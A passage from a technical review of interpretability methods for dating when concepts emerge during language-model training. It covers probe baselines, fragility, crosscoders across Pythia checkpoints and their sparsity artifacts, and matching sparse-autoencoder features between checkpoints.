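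A bag-of-words baseline can be just as high. Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, using sentences with misleading nouns before the verb. Looking up the last word before the verb was enough for 84.7% accuracy. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, but an onset threshold of 80% would have marked when it reached a level of accuracy that is possible without a language model.

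### Moral words and moral context in OLMo 2

Reblitz-Richardson used four sets of sentence pairs, in which the two sentences differ by a word or two. The probe classifies each sentence by kind, using activations averaged over all its tokens. Onset is the first checkpoint at which the probe's accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

| Test | Example of the difference | Bag of words | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
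|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral context | lied "to protect" / "to humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The onsets come in exactly the order of the bag-of-words scores, so the easier it is to sort a test's sentences by their words alone, the earlier the onset. The order may reflect this difference in difficulty, or the model may first learn moral words and later learn to combine words into a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the dates cannot separate the two explanations. The order of the last two tests is also uncertain, because two of four random splits of the moral-context data put the moral-context onset at step 7,000, after the grammar onset.

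The transfer test is much better evidence that the model encodes moral context. There are four types of moral-context pairs, which differ in motive, target, consequence or roles. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth can't rely on particular words, because the types share almost none of the words that matter. On the final model, the probe scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.60 for a bag-of-words classifier on the same test.

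On the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy starts at 0.55, reaches 0.67 at step 2,000 and levels off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. It passes 0.70 by step 3,000, 2,000 steps before the onset in the table.

These numbers weaken the claim about order. At its onset, the moral-words probe scored 0.76, below the 0.86 that word counts achieve, and it overtook them between steps 1,000 and 4,000. The transfer probe was already ahead of its own word-count baseline at step 2,000. If a concept counts as present only when a probe beats word counts, either probe could have met that standard first.

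### Word categories in Pythia's readout

He et al. probed weights instead of activations. They used the readout, the matrix that produces the model's scores for the next token, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. They took 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For each category, they trained a logistic probe to distinguish the rows of its members from all other rows, then tested it on a held-out third of the rows. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and on non-members, so labelling everything "not an animal" scores only 0.50.

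A category's onset was the first of three consecutive checkpoints where its score was at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its score at step 0. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, all 35 onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000, and 19 of them were at step 256. The median score rose from 0.50 at step 0 to 0.87 at the end of training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, onsets fell between steps 128 and 2,000, with a median of 512.

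Requiring categories to beat the controls would move the typical onset from step 256 to step 512, the next checkpoint tested. One control was a probe given only superficial facts about each token, such as its length, its frequency and whether it starts with a space. The median readout score exceeded this control only from step 512. The researchers also compared each category with random sets of similar tokens and with labels shuffled among similar tokens. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored higher than nearly all of these.

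The study also shows that a careless split between training and test data can produce false evidence of a concept. Tokens such as "dog" and "Dog" count as separate rows, and 37% of the category members in the test set had a variant of the same word in the training set. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with all variants of a word on the same side of the split. The typical onset didn't move, and the final median fell only to 0.84. But one category, nouns for relations, stayed at 0.50 throughout training, so its apparent onset had come entirely from variants of the same words.

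These dates mark when the readout began to group words by meaning. The activations can contain information before the readout uses it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last activation could identify whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy at step 512, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. The model's choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in that analysis, so the delay may be short.

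### What the probe can read and what the model answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared probes with model outputs on recalling which item was paired with which one-word task. In the main Pythia comparison, each prompt listed six pairs, with the tasks drawn from a pool of 25 words. Guessing from the whole pool gives 4% accuracy, but a probe that detects only which six task words are in the prompt can get 16.7% by guessing among them. The right baseline is 16.7%, because the concept being tested is the pairing.

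Whether a probe appears to succeed can depend on the baseline. A related test probed four code models for the final value of a variable in a program. For three of the models, the probe scored roughly three times as high as guessing from all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as high as guessing among the values present in the program. The test therefore did not show that the models had computed anything.

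On the pairing task, probes on the middle layer ended at 65–71% accuracy for the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two smaller models showed no reliable rise. Another implementation probed every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a layer chosen on separate data. The probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the accuracy of the model's own answers reached only 61%. When the final checkpoint answered incorrectly, the probe was right 95% of the time.

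When a probe finds the correct answer in the activations but the model answers wrongly, the information may still be present in the output scores, with the model only failing to rank the answers properly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, A and B. The model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. A always has the higher score, so the model answers A every time. A probe on the activations can be right on every one of the model's errors, but so can anyone who looks at the score for B.

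The researchers then tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one decoder on the last activation and another on the output scores for the 25 candidate words. They detected no difference between the two on 193 wrong answers from the final checkpoint. However, the decoders had only 20 training examples per word and were tested on a new prompt format. The decoders scored 14% and 18%, about the same as guessing among the six words in the prompt, so the test was too weak to show whether information is lost.

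### When the probe stops improving

In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the moral-words probe scored 0.94 at step 4,000 and 0.95 at step 36,000. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. If French sentences score +1 and English ones −1, accuracy is 100%, and it stays at 100% if the scores later become +5 and −5. AUC also reaches its maximum once the scores fully separate the two languages. After either measure saturates, it can't be used to tell when the concept's representation strengthens further, reorganises or changes direction.

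Reblitz-Richardson proposes a measure called fragility to recover this information. It adds random noise to the test activations, raising the standard deviation through 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The critical noise is the lowest level at which the probe's accuracy drops below 0.6. It should be higher for a concept whose classes are widely separated.

The average critical noise kept changing after accuracy levelled off, falling from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but this was mostly because the activations shrank. If every number in an activation halves, the same noise is twice as large relative to it, so the critical noise halves even though the classes overlap no more than before. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to a standard size, the critical noise was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0, which left almost no change in corrected fragility that could be dated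 to that period.

The paper still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer, including between checkpoints. That advice looks unsafe, because a layer's activations can change in size during training. Fragility may be more useful for comparing models. Three models fine-tuned on different collections of text had almost identical probe accuracy (0.74–0.75), but the one trained on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong" was more fragile. With rescaling, the difference in fragility between that model and a model trained on fables shrank by about two-thirds, and its 95% interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.91).

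Margin, the distance of the examples from the probe's boundary, also has no ceiling. Critical noise depends on both the margin and redundancy. A concept spread over many directions survives noise better, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that fragility cannot separate this effect from that of a larger margin. Measuring the margin directly would avoid that ambiguity. But like critical noise, the margin grows when the activations do, so it needs the same rescaling.

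*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) offers a useful check for any such measure. Wilam followed elements of Python, such as the for loop, through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model, and read its neurons directly instead of training a probe. The method compares, for example, each neuron's response to "for" in a real loop with its response to the same word in a comment or string, then repeats the measurement with newly generated prompts. The difference between the two results shows how much the measurement varies by chance. If two neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than that, the method does not date a change to the interval between them.

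Another idea is to measure how many labelled examples a probe needs. Two checkpoints might both allow 99% accuracy with 10,000 examples, while only the later one allows 90% with 50. When Wang and colleagues probed the 410-million-parameter Pythia for parts of speech, the probes scored 0.82 with all the training data, 0.80 with a quarter of it, 0.77 with a sixteenth and 0.72 with a sixty-fourth. The lower scores from small training sets leave more room for differences between checkpoints to show. But the researchers were checking the robustness of another measure and did not date concepts this way, so whether it works for dating is an open question. Small samples also make each score noisier, so the test would need many repetitions at every checkpoint.

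Concept Energy, which Wang and colleagues were checking, measures how much of the training loss's sensitivity to the activations lies along the probe's directions, relative to random directions, minus the same quantity for a random-label control. It can keep changing after the probe levels off, and about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. But the training step it assigns to a concept depends heavily on how that step is defined. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the earliest clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest rise for 9 of 12 concepts, but the step at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before it for only 4.

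A more dependable option is to give the probe a harder task. Scores on Reblitz-Richardson's moral-words test barely improve after step 4,000, but scores on the transfer test keep improving until about step 9,000. The later date is for a more demanding concept and needs its own controls.

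## Learning one dictionary for all checkpoints

A probe can show when a concept appears in training only if the researcher has labelled examples of it. A dictionary provides candidate features without needing labelled examples, and a crosscoder gives each feature the same index at every checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to follow features across layers and models, and Ge and colleagues adapted them to training checkpoints.

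### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activations at one layer. With 32 checkpoints, each token gives 32 activations, h₁ to h₃₂. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, a matrix Eₜ that turns the activation into one number per feature. The crosscoder adds these numbers up across checkpoints, with a constant b:

z = E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E₃₂h₃₂ + b

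It then sets the small entries of z to zero. This leaves a list f with one value per feature, most of them zero, and all the checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which gives feature i a direction dᵢₜ at checkpoint t. The crosscoder rebuilds each activation from the shared values and a constant cₜ:

ĥₜ = f₁d₁ₜ + f₂d₂ₜ + f₃d₃ₜ + … + cₜ

Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and constants together to minimise

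loss = Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints. The second is a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The decoder norm ‖dᵢₜ‖ is the length of feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint t, so fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖ is the size of the feature's contribution there. If the penalty covered only fᵢ, training could lower it by halving every fᵢ and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged.

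Suppose a feature has the value 2 on French text. French text moves the activation by 6 units in some direction at a late checkpoint, by 2 units at a middle one, and not at all at an early one. The crosscoder has to rebuild all three activations from the same value of 2, so it needs decoder norms of about 3, 1 and 0. A larger norm at the early checkpoint would raise the penalty, and it would also raise the error by adding something to the rebuilt activation that isn't in the real one.

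The general case follows from least squares. Let rₜ be the part of the activation that the constant and the other features leave unexplained. Without the penalty, the best direction for feature i at checkpoint t is

dᵢₜ = average of (fᵢ × rₜ) / average of fᵢ²

If rₜ has no relation to where the feature fires, the top of this fraction averages out to nearly zero.

Multiplying a feature's values by a constant and dividing its decoders by the same constant doesn't change the fit, as He and colleagues point out. The shape of a decoder-norm curve is therefore meaningful but its height is not, so researchers usually rescale each curve to a maximum of 1. Decoder norms rarely reach exactly zero. In Ge and colleagues' version, a feature is active at a checkpoint only if zᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖ exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and a decoder norm of 0.03, the feature is off when z is 2 (2 × 0.03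 = 0.06) and on when z is 4 (4 × 0.03 = 0.12). This design keeps features from dying permanently at some checkpoints, but it leaves absent features with small positive norms.

### What the crosscoders found in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, using 800 million tokens of text. The largest crosscoder for the small model had 98,304 features, and the largest for the large model had 32,768. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations about as well as dictionaries trained on single checkpoints.

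Most features fall into two groups. Initialisation features exist in the random network at step 0. Their norms drop and recover around step 128, then slowly decline. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various points after that. In the first two layers of the small model, most features are initialisation features, which fits other evidence that early layers mostly represent single tokens.

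Most emergent features have a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This percentage understates how long the features last, because many of the checkpoints come early in training. Only 21 of the 32 are at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears is present at 66% of them. To pass 60%, such a feature must last until at least step 130,000 of 143,000. A feature that appears at step 14,000 can't exceed 38%, however long it lasts.

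The features' directions also change around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they were before. After that, they rotate slowly and stay noticeably similar to what they were just after the change. This early change may largely be concepts replacing noise, rather than concepts moving to new directions, because the measurement covers emergent features, whose norms are small before step 1,000. A feature that barely exists has no well-defined direction, and two random directions in the small model's 768-dimensional activations are nearly perpendicular (their cosine similarity is typically about 0.04).

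Ge and colleagues also asked whether more complex features emerge later. They sampled 100 emergent features and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of each from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across many contexts), based on the ten texts where the feature fired most strongly. The correlation between complexity and the time of the peak was 0.309. With 100 features, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The relationship is probably real, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

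A clearer order appears among features with known functions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token arise around steps 1,000–5,000. Induction features, which fire when a pattern starts to repeat, and features specific to one kind of context mostly arise between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads need information about previous tokens.

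### What the model learns before step 1,000

The training loss falls fastest before most emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is learning word statistics in this period. They used KL divergence to compare the model's predictions with how often each token occurs in real text and how often each token follows a given token. Both divergences quickly fell to low values, while the training loss approached the loss of a perfect model of these frequencies.

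They also measured how much room the features take up. At a given checkpoint, the dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two identical features have ½ each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available 768 dimensions in the small model. Ge and colleagues conclude that initialisation features get squeezed together to make room for emergent ones. The total was a smaller share of the dimensions in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, probably because its dictionary was too small.

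This evidence supports an order of events but not a cause, and the timing could differ from step 1,000 under other training settings. Pythia's learning rate is still warming up at that step and peaks at step 1,430. He and colleagues tested how such settings affect the readout by training 31-million-parameter models and fitting crosscoders to the readout's weights. Halving the warm-up did not change when the typical feature peaked, but raising the readout's learning rate made it peak earlier. The peak came at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. When a feature peaks therefore depends on the training settings, at least in the readout of a very small model.

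Ge and colleagues found the same overall pattern in two other training runs of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, and in a GPT-2 model. They also found it when they used a different text collection, and when they used only every second checkpoint (16 of the 32), which still covered nearly all of training.

Leaving out the earliest checkpoints has a much larger effect. He and colleagues used the same kind of gate and penalty on the readout weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. When they fitted the crosscoder to checkpoints from step 0 onwards, 24% of the features were strong early and then decayed. This fell to 0.02% when they fitted a new crosscoder from step 256 onwards. Ignoring the early part of the first crosscoder's feature-strength curves did not reproduce the fall, so including checkpoints near initialisation changes which features the crosscoder learns.

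The penalty weight has a similar effect on the shares. In the 160-million-parameter model, raising it from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the share of "persistent" features from 1% to 83%. The timing of the largest changes was far more stable. In 20 of 21 crosscoders, they fell in the same window, steps 512–1,600. A crosscoder therefore seems more reliable for finding when many features change than for counting how many follow each pattern.

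### What a decoder norm measures

Since all the checkpoints contribute to f, a late checkpoint can define a feature that the crosscoder uses to describe an early checkpoint. Suppose the final model has a feature for sarcastic reviews, and sarcastic reviews often contain the word "great". An early checkpoint doesn't represent sarcasm, but its activations on "great" differ from its activations on other words. The least-squares formula then gives the feature a nonzero vector at the early checkpoint, along whatever direction encodes "great". The norm curve seems to show an early, weak form of sarcasm, even though the early model represents only the word. Probes have the same bag-of-words problem.

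Ge and colleagues checked decoder norms against probes, using a crosscoder with 6,144 features on Pythia-160M. For each feature at each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active. Across checkpoints, the correlation between a feature's decoder norm and its probe's error averaged −0.867 (standard deviation 0.153), so probes usually had lower error at checkpoints where the feature's norm was higher.

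The check is good evidence that decoder norms track presence, but it doesn't resolve the sarcasm problem, because the probes' labels also come from the shared f. A single jump can also produce a strong correlation. If a feature has a low norm and a high probe error at the 11 checkpoints before step 1,000, and a high norm and a low probe error at the other 21, the correlation will be close to −1 even if the two measures disagree about all the changes within each period. So the check is stronger evidence for the difference between the two periods than for the finer shape of a curve.

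A decoder norm depends only on what is in the activations, not on whether the model uses it. A crosscoder would give a large decoder norm even to the idle unit in the small network described earlier. Ge and colleagues therefore tested separately which features affect the model's output.

A feature's norm also depends on everything else in the activation, because Ge and colleagues rescale the activations so that every checkpoint has the same average length. In the GPT-2 model, signals for a token's position are very large at the start of training and take up much of that length, so the initialisation features have smaller norms at first and peak later than in Pythia. A feature's norm can therefore rise because the feature has grown or because something else has shrunk.

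### Features that falsely seem to belong to one model

Many researchers have used crosscoders to compare two models, usually a base model and the chat model made from it. A feature with a decoder norm near zero in the base model looks like a concept that chat training introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these "chat-only" features are artefacts of the L1 penalty, the simplest choice, in which Ω(u) = u and the penalty is proportional to the size of the contribution.

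In the first mechanism, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature that is present but weak. Suppose a feature's true contribution is c, the crosscoder gives it a contribution of u, and the loss is (c − u)² + u. The loss is lowest when u = c − ½, or when u is zero if c is below ½. If the feature's true contribution is 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the crosscoder gives it 2.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The feature then looks chat-only, and the missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

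With checkpoints, the same mechanism would make a concept seem to appear late. Ge and colleagues avoid L1 and use Ω(u) = tanh(u), which rises like L1 for small contributions but levels off at 1 for large ones. Here is an invented concept that grows over four checkpoints, with both penalties at the same weight:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
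| With L1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| With tanh | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 3.00 |

The tanh penalty fixes the shrinkage at the last checkpoint but not at the first two, and the onset occurs at early checkpoints. How much this matters depends on the penalty's weight, which Ge and colleagues set to 0.3. For a feature that rarely fires, this weight removes only contributions shorter than about 0.15, which is probably negligible because activations in the small model have an average length of about 28. The effect is larger for features that fire often, because the penalty includes an extra term for frequency.

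The second mechanism is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept, and its feature has the value α. A single shared feature adds α‖d_base‖ + α‖d_chat‖ to the L1 penalty. The crosscoder could instead use one feature that exists only in the base model and another that exists only in the chat model. These add α‖d_base‖ and α‖d_chat‖, so the total penalty is the same. The reconstructions are also identical, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features with exactly the same direction in the crosscoder they trained.

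### Two remedies

Latent scaling tests a suspicious feature after training. It takes the feature's chat direction d and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = Σ f (d · h_base) / Σ f²‖d‖²

The sums run over tokens. Dividing by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. To identify the mechanism, the researcher repeats the calculation on two parts of the activations, the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors. A high ratio in the errors suggests shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left the concept out, while a high ratio in the reconstructions suggests decoupling, because other features already rebuild it.

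Minder and colleagues applied this to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base and chat models. Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

The other remedy is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of a penalty on size. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest contributions in a batch of n tokens and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing forces a small decoder norm to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the two halves take up two of the n × k places. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the latent-scaling test.

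To check whether the remaining features account for the difference in behaviour, Minder and colleagues then added features from the chat model to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They compared the 3,176 features with the largest norm differences in each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of these features reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50% near the start of the response, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the half with the larger norm differences did no better than the other half. These results come from one layer of a small model, though they saw similar artefacts in other model pairs.

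Even a feature that passes may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old concept that now activates on different texts.

### From two models to many checkpoints

Later work comparing two models, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), uses BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the method to three models: a student before and after learning from a teacher, and the teacher itself. These studies don't establish whether the method gives correct dates during pretraining, and there are reasons for concern.

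BatchTopK favours features that many models share. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it chooses a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models (1.2 in total) over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. This bias gets much stronger with 32 checkpoints. A feature that reduces the error by just 0.1 at each of the 21 checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards (2.1 in total) is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 at only two checkpoints (2.0 in total). The dictionary could therefore miss short-lived concepts, such as whatever makes Pythia-160M give the wrong name a higher probability around step 2,000. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the top features separately for each model, but this brought back decoupling.

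The tanh penalty has the opposite problem, because it does not rule out decoupling. Ge and colleagues add up the penalty one checkpoint at a time. A feature that lasts from step 1,000 to the end therefore gets the same total penalty as two identical features, one that stops at step 34,000 and another that takes over at step 47,000. He and colleagues' version penalizes the split pair less, because its extra frequency penalty counts a feature's use across all checkpoints together.

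The main thing discouraging a split is the limited number of features in the dictionary. Ge and colleagues did find splits, but describe them as rare and mostly limited to features that fire often. For example, three features of Pythia-160M all fired on long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries had more features for it in total. Ge and colleagues attribute the splits to small changes in what the concept fires on. The tie in the penalty could also explain them, and both explanations could be true.

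Because of the split, a researcher following only the last of the three features would date the concept to late in training, although it had been there since about step 2,000. Splits like this may partly explain why the induction features in the larger model seem so late. They mostly arise after step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in other models within the first 5 billion. Before reporting an onset or a disappearance, it is worth searching the whole dictionary for features with a similar direction at neighbouring checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues did with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7.

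Latent scaling also needs a change because it assumes that a concept has the same direction in both models. Ge and colleagues found that directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, so applying a late direction to an early checkpoint would give a ratio near zero even if the concept were present in another direction. A natural fix is to fit a new direction at each checkpoint by applying the earlier least-squares formula to the reconstruction errors.

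In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) applied both remedies to crosscoders with many conditions. They studied changes in parliamentary language, and their conditions were languages or historical periods instead of checkpoints. They called a feature specific to one condition if its largest decoder norm was at least four times its second largest, then used latent scaling to look for features wrongly labelled as specific. The fourfold threshold would work poorly for closely spaced checkpoints, because a feature that grows smoothly has almost the same norm at neighbouring ones.

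Their other safeguard would transfer better to checkpoints. They trained a second crosscoder on data with the conditions shuffled, so any feature that looked condition-specific had to be an artefact. They relied on the split between shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder had at least twice as many specific features as the shuffled one. The equivalent for checkpoints would be to shuffle the checkpoint labels on the activations.

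### The cost

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, so its size is roughly

2 × number of checkpoints × number of features × activation length

Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder on Pythia-160M has 2 × 32 × 98,304 × 768, or about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model. Their crosscoder for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 8.6 billion. Using all 154 public checkpoints instead of 32 would raise the Pythia-160M crosscoder's count to 23 billion. Each layer also needs its own crosscoder.

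The activations also require a lot of computation and storage. Every checkpoint has to process the same 800 million tokens, or 25.6 billion in total. Storing the activations at two bytes per number would take about 39 terabytes for the small model and more than 200 for the large one. Ge and colleagues spread the checkpoints over several processors, which exchange only the sums that form z. Bayazit and colleagues avoid most of the computation and storage by using only a few checkpoints around known changes.

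Fitting a crosscoder to weights takes much less compute because it needs no text. He et al. estimate 16–32 GPU-hours for the readout of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They also tested whether a crosscoder can describe checkpoints it was not trained on, by averaging the encoders and decoders of the two nearest checkpoints it was trained on. For the 160-million-parameter model, this reconstructed eight unseen checkpoints almost as well as those the crosscoder was trained on. The earliest of the eight was step 10,000, so the test does not cover the period around step 1,000, when the features change most and extra checkpoints would be most useful.

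## Training a dictionary at each checkpoint and matching the features

A sparse autoencoder trained on a single checkpoint learns features from that checkpoint alone, whereas in a crosscoder, late checkpoints help define the features that describe early ones. But when each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, feature 500 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 500 in the next. The researcher has to match the features, and matching errors can look like concepts appearing or disappearing.

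### Matching by firing pattern and by direction

To match by firing pattern, the researcher runs the same tokens through both checkpoints and records the value of every feature on every token. The score for feature u at the earlier checkpoint and feature v at the later one is the correlation

r(u, v) = Σ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √( Σ (uₛ − ū)² × Σ (vₛ − v̄)² )

where uₛ is the value of u on token s and ū is its average. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. It pairs features even when the best available partner is poor, so the researcher discards pairs below a cut-off. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use 0.5. An unmatched feature counts as a death if it is in the earlier dictionary and as a birth if it is in the later one.

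To match features by direction, researchers compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity, often with a cut-off of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter test, in which the encoder vectors must give the same pairing and pass the same cut-off. Agreement between the two pairings isn't enough by itself because both can match a feature to the same partner when the similarity is only moderate, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

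In this invented example with ten tokens, the early dictionary has features for French (tokens 1–2), questions (3–4) and numbers (5–8). The late dictionary has features X, Y and Z. Every feature is 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. Each cell gives the firing correlation, then the cosine similarity.

| | X (tokens 1–2) | Y (tokens 3–4) | Z (token 8, a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (1–2) | 1.00 / 0.10 | −0.25 / 0.90 | −0.17 / 0 |
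| Questions (3–4) | −0.25 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.10 | −0.17 / 0 |
| Numbers (5–8) | −0.41 / 0 | −0.41 / 0 | 0.41 / 0.90 |

The two methods disagree about all three features. Matching by firing pattern identifies X as the French feature and Y as the question feature. Because 0.41 is below the cut-off, it counts the numbers feature as dead and Z as newly born. Matching by direction identifies X as the question feature, Y as the French feature, and Z as the numbers feature, which is still alive.

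Firing patterns are usually better than directions for judging whether a concept persists, but directions are usually better for predicting whether an old probe or steering vector will still work.

Both methods have trouble when a feature splits in two, because one-to-one pairing matches the original to one half and records the other as a new feature. Long chains of matches can also link features that are not similar. If A correlates at 0.5 with B, and B at 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so it helps to compare the first feature in a chain directly with the last.

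### Two dictionaries of the same checkpoint already differ

A feature missing from the next checkpoint's dictionary is often still in the model, although matching assumes it is not. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and different seeds give different dictionaries even on identical activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and dictionaries from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Top-k dictionaries, which keep only the k largest feature values for each token, varied more across seeds than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

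The share of features that can be matched depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a match in a second seed for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in dictionaries of 4,096, and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768, though the largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few were close to that average. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary. A failed match can therefore mean that the new dictionary has divided the same part of the space differently.

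This can give a false picture of when features appear and disappear. Suppose a model doesn't change over four checkpoints, and a researcher trains an independent dictionary on each. A feature that reappears from one dictionary to the next with probability 0.95 has an 86% chance of matching all three times. A feature that reappears with probability 0.3 has only a 3% chance. The first will usually look persistent and the second short-lived, although the model represents both throughout.

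The control is to first match two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different random seeds, using the same dictionary size, sparsity, training data and matching rule. Suppose 60% of features match between seeds, and 54% match between steps 10,000 and 40,000. Then 40% would fail to match even if the model hadn't changed, which accounts for most of the 46% that failed between checkpoints. The change in the model accounts only for the drop from 60% to 54%, or about a tenth of the features that could have matched.

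Training dictionaries with several seeds at each checkpoint also lets the researcher test individual features. If a feature appears in 98% of dictionaries at one checkpoint and in none of five at the next, chance is not a plausible explanation for its absence. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied an image model, recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have similar directions.

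### Starting each dictionary from the last one

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid matching altogether. Their method, SAE-Track, starts each dictionary from the trained weights of the previous one, so each feature keeps the same number across checkpoints. This warm start also saves a lot of compute. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the first dictionary trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. Over 57 checkpoints, that comes to 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every dictionary had needed 300 million.

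Features for single tokens were present from the first checkpoint, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. The directions of many features kept changing after their meanings had settled.

A warm start can make separate concepts look like a single feature that changed. Suppose feature 500 fires on French until the model stops representing French at that layer. Further training of the dictionary may then move feature 500 to another useful direction, such as one for legal text. The feature would appear to shift from French to law, even though one concept ended and another began. A warm start can also hide a change, because a short training run may leave features near their old directions even where a dictionary trained from scratch would look quite different.

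Other work suggests that shared initialisation has a strong effect. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that it explained the apparent stability of archetypal sparse autoencoders, one kind of dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that when dictionaries with 16,384 features were retrained with a new seed, over 99.5% of features still had their best match at the same index. With independent random initialisation, about one feature per dictionary would do so by chance, so the two runs very probably started from the same dictionary.

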